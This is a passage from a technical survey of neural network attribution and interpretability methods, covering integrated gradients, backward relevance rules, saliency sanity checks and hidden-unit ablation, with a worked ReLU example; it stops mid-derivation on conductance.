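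The choice of baseline matters as much as it does for masking. From a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where y is 1, y does not change along the path, so both scores are 0. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is a problem when the black pixels are part of the subject, as in a photograph of a blackbird.

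The method has helped researchers find faults in models. It showed that the name "charles" triggered the yes/no label in a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. In a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed identical scores for atoms that had different neighbours. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

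### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of unnatural test images. They therefore designed the method to satisfy a set of axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one value and give different outputs, that value gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: an input that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero.
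- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions are the same.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

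Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route from the baseline, satisfy the dummy, invariance, completeness and linearity axioms together. They took this result from economics, where it is about how to share a joint cost. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false as stated. The economic theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. They repaired the claim by adding the axiom that scores cannot be negative if the function never decreases.

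Even a correct uniqueness theorem would leave a choice between attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x1, because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

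### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions survive a harmless change in how images are encoded. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate. If the shift adds m to every image, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w·m, and its score is unchanged:

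w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later activations were therefore the same too, and both networks classified 98.3% of digits correctly. Their input gradients were also identical. Gradient times input changed because the same gradients now multiplied different pixel values. Integrated gradients also changed with a baseline of zeros, but not with a black image as the baseline. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients changed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the attribution map.

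In the example network, subtracting 1 from both inputs changes (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the units, adjusted to compensate for the shift, become ReLU(x1 + 1), ReLU(x2 + 1) and ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1). A baseline of (0, 0) now equals the input, so both scores drop from 0.5 to 0. Moving the baseline to (−1, −1) restores them.

Whenever the baseline shifts along with the data, x − x′, the gradients along the line and the scores all stay the same. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against assuming that the number zero means "absent", but a weaker one against integrated gradients itself. Choosing a baseline is still difficult, and Kindermans and colleagues add that a misleading one is harder to notice by eye in audio and text.

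### Predicting behaviour from a score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, we can't safely infer from a positive score that raising the input would raise the output, or from a score of zero that changing the input would leave the output unchanged. People often use attributions to make these predictions.

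The class consists of methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method derived from Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one input moves by up to δ from its current value. It assumes that the input can move that far in either direction, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption.

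The user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether its output rises or falls with the input, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

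specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who tosses a coin without looking at the model achieves equality, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

An example with a single input variable x illustrates the proof. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness forces the score to be F(1) − F(0). The function F(x) = x gets a score of 1, and so does a function that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first function's output but lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model's output can always vary between the baseline and the input in this way, so any local behaviour can accompany any score.

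The plain gradient distinguishes these two functions because it is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to an input, while methods that are complete and linear can still fail. Integrated gradients achieve completeness by including the function's behaviour far from the input, which can hide its sensitivity near the input.

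Worst cases may be rare in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and measured how the output changed when they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the methods could identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

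Their remedy is to state the end task precisely and then test it by running the model. Suppose the task is to find out whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and assume that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials on a single feature would detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten watermark pixels changing together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so the remedy suits questions about a few features better than questions about a whole image.

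The integrated gradients at (1, 1) are still correct, since scores of 0.5 and 0.5 fairly divide the difference in output between (1, 1) and (0, 0). But they would mislead someone predicting the effect of nudging x1, or of masking x1 alone, because both effects are zero.

### Recent tests on language models and image classifiers

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance. It rejects gradient methods under this definition because gradients measure sensitivity to very small changes, and the changes people make are larger. Experiments on current open models give more mixed results.

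Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beat, so a method no better than random selection should score about 50%.

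The win rate for gradients ranged from 29.5% with GPT-2 to 97.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, both on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Gradients fell below 50% in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task, several of them only narrowly, compared with 4 of 28 for the models' attention weights. Where gradients did poorly, they often ranked function words at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the meaning. GPT-2's win rate on the sentence task varied from 14.7% to 68.6% when only the wording of the prompt changed.

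Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used a gentler test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They blanked each token at random, with a probability that depended on its score, instead of deleting a fixed set. They also adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of tokens. When the test favored keeping high-scoring tokens, saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients all preserved the output better than random scores on both models. When it favored removing those tokens, the three methods beat random scores on average on one model. On the other model, they averaged 0.490, 0.493 and 0.499, respectively, compared with 0.499 for random scores.

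These tests remove text, which is a much larger change than the infinitesimal one a gradient describes, so some failures are expected. The tests are still relevant because people usually use an attribution to learn which words mattered.

Attribution maps for image classifiers similarly disagree. Nieradzik and colleagues compared 16 kinds of map, most of them using gradients, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The maps had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another on ResNet-50 and only 0.22 on the newer ConvNeXt-tiny. They also devised a test that changes all the pixels very slightly instead of blacking some out. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, did best on this test. However, they used gradients to choose the changes, which may favour gradient-based maps.

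### Different units behind the same gradient

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) interprets the implementation invariance axiom as requiring attributions to ignore every aspect of a model's implementation, including its architecture. Hidden units are part of the implementation, so under this reading, attributions that satisfy the axiom can't show how a network works internally.

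For inputs that are not negative, the example network computes the same function as a network with a single hidden unit:

k = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

y = 1 − k

At (1, 1), both networks output 1, both input gradients are 0, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) are 0.5 for each input. The gradient is zero in the original network because the effects of three active units cancel, and in the new one because the only hidden unit, k, is off. Setting h3 to 0 raises the original network's output from 1 to 2, while setting k to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0. Masking the inputs and watching only the output could not distinguish the networks either, since, like the gradient methods, it depends only on the function from input to output.

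Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that training may reach either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and that credit for the output should not depend on which one it reaches. That is reasonable if the question is which inputs mattered. They acknowledge that their method does not explain how the inputs interact or what logic the network uses. Fel (2024) found a related limit in practice in *Sparks of Explainability*. Attribution maps helped people notice biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones, perhaps because a map shows where in an image the network is sensitive but not what it has recognised there.

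The backward pass computes slopes for the hidden units before it reaches the input, and researchers have extended integrated gradients to these units. At (1, 1), the slope of y with respect to h3 is −1, although the slopes with respect to both inputs are 0. An input map loses the hidden units' slopes because it sums over the paths from each input to y.

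## Tracing activations back from a unit to the input

The input gradient sums the contributions of every path from an input to the output, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel, as they do at (1, 1) in the example network. Backtracking also works backward through the hidden units, but many of its rules avoid this cancellation by following only the paths that raise the output.

### CNN Fixations

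Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, traced a classifier's label back to individual pixels, which they compared to the points where a person's eyes rest on a picture. Their method needs only the network's weights and the activations from one forward pass. It works as follows:

1. Mark the unit for the predicted label in the last layer. The trace can also start from any other unit.
2. In a fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, multiply each lower unit's activation by the weight that connects it to the marked unit. Mark every lower unit whose product is positive.
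3. In a convolutional layer, take the block of activations that feeds the marked unit, multiply it by the unit's weights, and add up the products within each channel. Choose the channel with the largest sum and mark one position in it.
4. In a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, mark the position of that activation.
5. Do this for every marked unit, merge duplicates, and continue down to the image. The marked pixels are the fixations.

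In step 3, the published algorithm picks the position with the largest product. In their experiments, Mopuri and colleagues instead kept the same position as in the layer above, because this took less computation and made no significant difference. Where a network adds two branches, the trace follows the branch with the larger activation.

In the example network at input (1, 1), the products of activation and weight at y are 1 for h1, 1 for h2 and −1 for h3. The trace marks h1 and h2 but not h3, and from h1 and h2 it reaches x1 and x2.

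Mopuri and colleagues tested the method by drawing a box around the fixations in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. An answer counted as correct only if the network classified the object correctly and the area shared by the drawn box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. Part of every error rate below therefore comes from the classifier, not the tracing. Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM combine the channels of the last convolutional layer into a map.

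| Localisation error (%) | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN Fixations | 65.70 | 55.22 | 57.53 | 54.31 | 56.72 |
| Gradient | 65.17 | 61.12 | 61.31 | 57.97 | 67.49 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 72.31 | 64.18 | 69.25 | 65.94 | 64.97 |
| CAM | 67.19 | 57.20 | 60.09 | 48.34 | 55.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 71.16 | 56.51 | 74.26 | 64.84 | 75.29 |

CNN Fixations had the lowest error on two networks and the second lowest on the other three. CAM requires a particular pooling layer, so its figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 come from modified and retrained networks. The trace has no adjustable settings, but drawing the boxes required two, a radius and a threshold. Mopuri and colleagues discarded any fixation with too few others within the radius, and they chose both settings on separate images.

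Mopuri and colleagues also added almost invisible adversarial noise to photographs, which changed the network's answer. The fixations stayed on the object, and they presented this as robustness. But if the fixations explain the label, we would expect them to change when the label does. There is some evidence that they do depend on the label. In misclassified photographs containing several objects, fixations traced from the wrong label landed on the object it named, such as a loafer or a macaque.

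### Five backward rules

Older methods pass numbers backward instead of marks. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ the weight from i to a unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ the value that the backward pass has already given to j. Let gⱼ be 1 if unit j is active and 0 if it is off, and let (…)⁺ turn a negative number into 0. The rules are then:

Gradient: Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × gⱼ × Rⱼ

Deconvolutional network: Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (Rⱼ)⁺

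Guided backpropagation: Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × gⱼ × (Rⱼ)⁺

Basic layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Positive-only rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺) × Rⱼ

The gradient multiplies the weights along each path of active units and adds up the products. The deconvolutional network drops negative values on the way back but lets positive values through inactive units. At (1, −1) in the example network, h2 is off and the gradient for x2 is 0, but the deconvolutional rule gives x2 a score of 1. Guided backpropagation drops negative values and also blocks values at inactive units. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that negative gradients are dropped because they lower the activation of the unit that the researcher wants to visualise.

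The two remaining rules also use the activations. Both divide each unit's value among the units that feed it, in proportion to activation times weight, so the total is conserved. One of them counts only positive contributions. Excitation backpropagation uses this positive-only rule and treats the shares as probabilities, and a common variant of LRP uses it too. Researchers have since adapted relevance rules to circuits in language models.

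Basic LRP is closer to the gradient than it looks. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that in ReLU networks it equals gradient times input. To see why, suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼGⱼ for each unit j in the layer above, where Gⱼ is the gradient with respect to aⱼ. For an active unit, aⱼ is the same sum that appears in the denominator, so the two cancel:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) × aⱼGⱼ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼGⱼ = aᵢGᵢ

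This holds only if the network has no biases or the rule treats each bias as an extra input. The rules give the following values at (1, 1). The gradient, deconvolutional and guided rules start with 1 at the output, and the other two start with the output's value, which is also 1.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | h3 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | 1 | 1 | dropped | 1 | 1 |
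| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | dropped | 1 | 1 |
| Basic LRP | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under basic LRP, h3 passes −1 to x1, −1 to x2 and +1 to its own bias. Both inputs end at 0, and the bias receives the whole output of 1. This accurately describes the network near (1, 1), where y is a constant set by that bias. If we leave the bias out of the denominator, h3 passes −0.5 to each input. Both inputs then end at 0.5, so together they receive all of the credit instead of none.

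The positive-only rule also assigns 0.5 to each input, as integrated gradients did from a baseline of (0, 0), but it assigns 0 to h3, the unit that makes the output saturate.

### Randomising the weights

If an attribution map depends on what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by randomising layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and comparing the map with the original at each stage. The paper uses an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on digits and clothing.

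Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signs in their maps became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a bird in the photograph remained visible through several more stages. Adebayo and colleagues think the bird stayed visible because of the multiplication by the input, since an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some attribution maps.

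In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised its training images and learned nothing useful about the classes. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Later work found more failures and corrected one detail. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to randomised weights. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical even when early layers were random. Guided backpropagation does depend on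 the early layers, but it is largely insensitive to the later ones, which determine the label.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why a random network can produce such a clear picture. They consider a network with one convolutional layer of N random filters. Take one patch p of the image. Filter i has weights wᵢ, its unit has an outgoing weight Vᵢ to the class score, and gᵢ is 1 if the filter responds to the patch. Guided backpropagation then gives the patch a map proportional to

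(1/N) × Σᵢ (Vᵢ)⁺ × gᵢ × wᵢ ≈ E[(V)⁺] × E[g × w]

The first average on the right is positive. The second points in the direction of p, because only filters that have a positive dot product with p respond to it, and their components perpendicular to p cancel. With enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class the trace started from. The ordinary gradient has Vᵢ in place of (Vᵢ)⁺, and since the average of Vᵢ is 0, only noise remains.

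The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error small. In a fully connected network, each unit has a weight for every pixel, and even 70,000 hidden units recovered the image less well than 64 convolutional filters. The deconvolutional network recovers the image only if the network has max-pooling, which lets active units through and so has much the same effect as the missing gⱼ.

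Training changes this, because trained filters respond to some patches and not to others. In a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation kept the edges of the animal and lost much of the background, which Nie and colleagues call partial recovery. The result was much the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights. They also added adversarial noise to a photograph of a panda until the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided and deconvolutional maps hardly changed. Mopuri and colleagues counted the same kind of result in favour of CNN Fixations, but here it is evidence that the maps do not explain the label.

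### Rules that lose track of later layers

The positive-only rule fails for another reason. Each backward step multiplies the credit by a matrix with no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix C has the form cγᵀ, so for any vector v,

Cv = c × (γᵀv)

The term in brackets is a single number, so the map always has the pattern c, and the vector v that the later layers send back changes only its scale.

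This can happen quickly. For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each passes two thirds of its credit to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the credit starts on the left, the left unit three layers down receives 51.9% of it. If it all starts on the right, that unit receives 48.1%, so the two starting points are almost indistinguishable.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images per network by sending random vectors backward from a late layer. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, almost every modified rule made the vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were basic LRP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares activations with those on a reference input and lets positive and negative credit influence each other. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles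 spaniel" were nearly identical.

Researchers had already noticed this insensitivity to the label and proposed remedies, such as subtracting the map for all other labels or using basic LRP in the last layers. Sixt and colleagues found that these remedies increase the differences between labels but don't remove the convergence in the layers below. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because standard image datasets usually show one kind of object per picture, so a map of the main object looks like a good explanation of the label.

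None of these three groups tested CNN Fixations. Its rule also drops negative contributions, but it selects units instead of averaging over them, so the rank-1 proof does not apply to it directly.

### Criticism of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop LRP. They compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranks these methods in almost the opposite order.

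One reason is that a method could score very well on the randomisation test by producing random pixels. The test usually gives a better score when two maps are less similar, and two maps of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise.

A network with random top layers is also still partly the original network. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active channels also tend to keep a large influence. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times larger. By Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights give the group with smaller activations the larger positive contribution only about 3% of the time.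 In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the training task as a possible confounder in the test and builds custom tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well.

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map. Their criticism doesn't apply to the evidence from changing the label, because that comparison uses one trained network and randomises nothing. The two sets of results may be compatible. A map that always outlines the main object would do well when researchers blur its highest-scoring patches, since the object usually drives the prediction, and badly when they ask for a map for a different label. Masking tests are not decisive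 either. Sixt and colleagues cite one that retrains the network on the masked images, where guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than random scores.

### The alignment account

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule. Both drop negative terms, and Zheng and colleagues argue that this turns the map towards the input. They measure alignment as the cosine similarity between the map R and the input x:

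α(R, x) = (R · x) / (‖R‖ × ‖x‖)

Their theorem for a single hidden layer resembles Nie and colleagues' theorem, but instead of Gaussian weights it assumes only that the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. They then argue that the effect accumulates, because a backward signal aligned with one layer's activations improves the alignment in the layer below. Randomising the top layers does not interrupt this process, so the map barely changes.

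Three experiments on VGG-16 compare this account with its rivals:

- Random weights drawn from a ring, which are not Gaussian but favour no direction, gave about the same alignment as Gaussian weights. Uniformly distributed weights did much worse. The proof by Nie and colleagues covers only the Gaussian case.
- Deleting most of the weights in the top layers removed much of the map, although randomising them had not. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation.
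- Traces that started only from the weakest 10% of active units in a high layer produced nearly the same map as traces from the strongest 10%. This counts against Binder and colleagues' emphasis on large activations.

The deletion experiment is less conclusive than it seems. The rank-1 theorem does not cover matrices that tend towards having a column of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, and deleting nearly all the weights may well produce such matrices.

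Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses, rather than how much each pixel matters. That is plausible for a trained network, which filters out background. But alignment is strongest in random networks, which have learned nothing, so a recognisable map is not evidence that the network used what it shows. In a more direct test, the researchers fed guided maps back into a classifier as if they were images and measured how much the class evidence changed. When the evidence stayed similar, the classifier was more often right about the original image.

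### Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, return to a rule with an exact algebraic meaning. On a fixed input, many layers amount to multiplying the incoming activations by a matrix, although the matrix itself depends on the input. Leaving biases aside, the whole network can then be written as

f(x) = W(x) × x

The pullback of a class score is the row of W(x) for that class. Its dot product with the input is exactly the score. The gradient contains an additional term because it also measures how W(x) changes with x.

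In a ReLU network, the pullback and the gradient are the same, since a small change to the input normally doesn't switch any unit on or off. At (1, 1), the pullback of y is 0 for both inputs, and the bias, treated as an extra input, accounts for y's value of 1. The pullback and the gradient differ for smooth activation functions such as SiLU, defined as z × σ(z), where σ rises gradually from 0 to 1. The pullback multiplies by σ(z), and the gradient multiplies by σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = −2, the pullback's factor is positive (0.119) but the gradient's is negative (−0.091), so raising z slightly would lower the unit's activation.

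In an attention layer, the pullback holds the attention weights fixed and traces only the information passed through them, as attribution graphs for language models do. The trace therefore omits any influence an input has on the attention weights.

Satkiewicz and colleagues found plain pullbacks noisy, so their method, Semantic Pullbacks, replaces the ReLU's on-or-off switch with a gradual one in the backward pass. Units just below zero then contribute a little. At (1, 1) the result stays the same, because all three hidden units have a score of 1 and the softened paths still cancel.

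Infidelity is the average squared error from using a map to predict how the output will change when patches of the image are covered. On 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50, it was 65 for the softened pullback and 598 for the gradient. The softened pullback's maps also depended on the label. The similarity between its maps for the correct class and a random one averaged −0.08, compared with 1.00 for the deconvolutional network, whose maps were effectively identical. On another test, the correlation between the softened pullback's scores for masked pixels and the resulting drop in output was only 0.10, though this was higher than for every other method except a close variant.

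### One trace, two mechanisms

Satkiewicz and colleagues warn that people may mistake a compelling explanation for a guarantee of causal validity. The example network shows how this can happen. Deleting h3 changes the output to y′ = h1 + h2. For every input without negative values, CNN Fixations marks the same units and inputs in both networks, because it never followed h3 in the original. Guided backpropagation also gives the same scores in both. Yet at (1, 1), masking x1 lowers y′ from 2 to 1 and leaves y at 1. These traces therefore don't distinguish the original network, which saturates, from the modified one, which does not.

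Basic LRP does distinguish them, because it keeps the negative path through h3. But like gradient times input, it gives each input a score of 0, even though masking both inputs changes y. A backward trace records a path of activity, and the chosen rule determines which parts of the mechanism appear in it.

Measuring a unit's effect on the output requires changing the unit and running the network forward. At the input (1, 1), setting h1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, a drop twice as large as the 0.5 that the positive-only rule assigns to h1. Setting h3 to 0 raises y from 1 to 2, although the rule gives h3 no credit.

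## Scoring hidden units in image classifiers and switching them off

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues found units in a scene classifier that respond to beds, lamps and other objects, but they did not switch those units off to test whether the classifier relied on them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran that test on VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognize 365 scene categories.

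### Matching units to concepts and removing them

Bau and colleagues did not ask people to name what each unit responds to. They used a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which parts of an image show a given concept, and gave it 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions across all images. They then scored how well the unit matches a concept by intersection over union (IoU):

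IoU = (share of positions where the unit is above its threshold and the concept is present) / (share of positions where at least one of these holds)

Bau and colleagues labelled each unit with its best-matching concept and left out matches with an IoU below 4%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The 4% cut-off is stricter than it sounds, because a unit is above its threshold at only 1% of positions. Its IoU with a concept that covers 10% of positions therefore cannot exceed 10%. One unit had an IoU of 9.0% with aeroplanes, although the training labels had no aeroplane class. A simple threshold on that unit's activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

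Bau and colleagues removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on other images. They measured accuracy for a single class with a balanced two-way test of that class against all the others, so guessing scores 50%.

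| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for other classes were similar. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its two-way accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

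This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on a small group of units for each class, but weaker evidence that the group matters only to that class, because an average over 365 classes can hide substantial losses in the others. The test set had 100 images per class, or 36,500 in all, and a fall of 0.7 points is about 250 images. Ski resorts account for at most 100 of those, so the other classes must have lost at least 150 or so correct answers.

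*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an older finding that removing units selective for one class harmed overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Averaging over classes may also explain this result, since a unit can be vital to one class in 365 and barely affect overall accuracy.

The removals show that the network depends on a unit that overlaps with snow, but they do not show that the unit is useful because it detects snow. Tests with adversarial noise give some support to the units' labels. When Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom, the snow, mountain, house and tree detectors became less active, and the bed and sofa detectors became active where the photograph showed neither. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original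 class or the false one.

They also applied the method to a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 tree units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and the network drew the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky, so the effect depended on the surrounding activations.

### Influence as an average slope

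Removing units one at a time takes many runs, whereas a single backward pass gives every unit's slope. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, build a score from these slopes. They cut the network at one layer and write it as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the list of the layer's activations and g computes the output from them. The internal influence of unit j is

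χⱼ(f, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂hⱼ at h(x)) × P(x) dx

A unit's influence is the average slope of the output f with respect to that unit, taken over a distribution P of inputs. It is the ordinary gradient if P contains a single image, and it describes a class if P contains all images of that class. The user also chooses f, which can be the difference between two class scores. When f was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential channel in a middle layer responded to the top of the car.

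Leino and colleagues prove that this is the only measure that satisfies a set of axioms. One requires a linear model's influences to equal its coefficients. Another requires the measure to depend only on the network's behaviour on inputs that P covers, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable.

The researchers tested the score on the 4,096 units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. For one class at a time, they kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence, set the rest to zero, and called the result an expert. They tried many group sizes and reported the best recall, the share of the class's images that the expert recognised. Precision was 1.0 throughout.

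| Class | Original network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

As few as 1% of the units could match the original network when chosen by influence, but at least half were needed when chosen by activation. An expert probably beats the original partly because it lacks the units that support competing classes, so its high recall doesn't measure how the full network works. The difference between the results of choosing by influence and by activation is more informative, since both sets of units went through the same procedure.

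### Conductance

A slope does not reflect how far a unit's activation has moved. In the example network at (2, 1), the influence of h1 is 1, but h1 has the value 2, and setting it to 0 lowers y by 2. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a score that includes the movement. Conductance is the part of the integrated gradients that passes through a given unit h:

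Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

Both slopes are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line from the baseline to the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it simplifies. Along the line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which xᵢ changes with α, so by the chain rule the sum over inputs is just the rate at which h changes:

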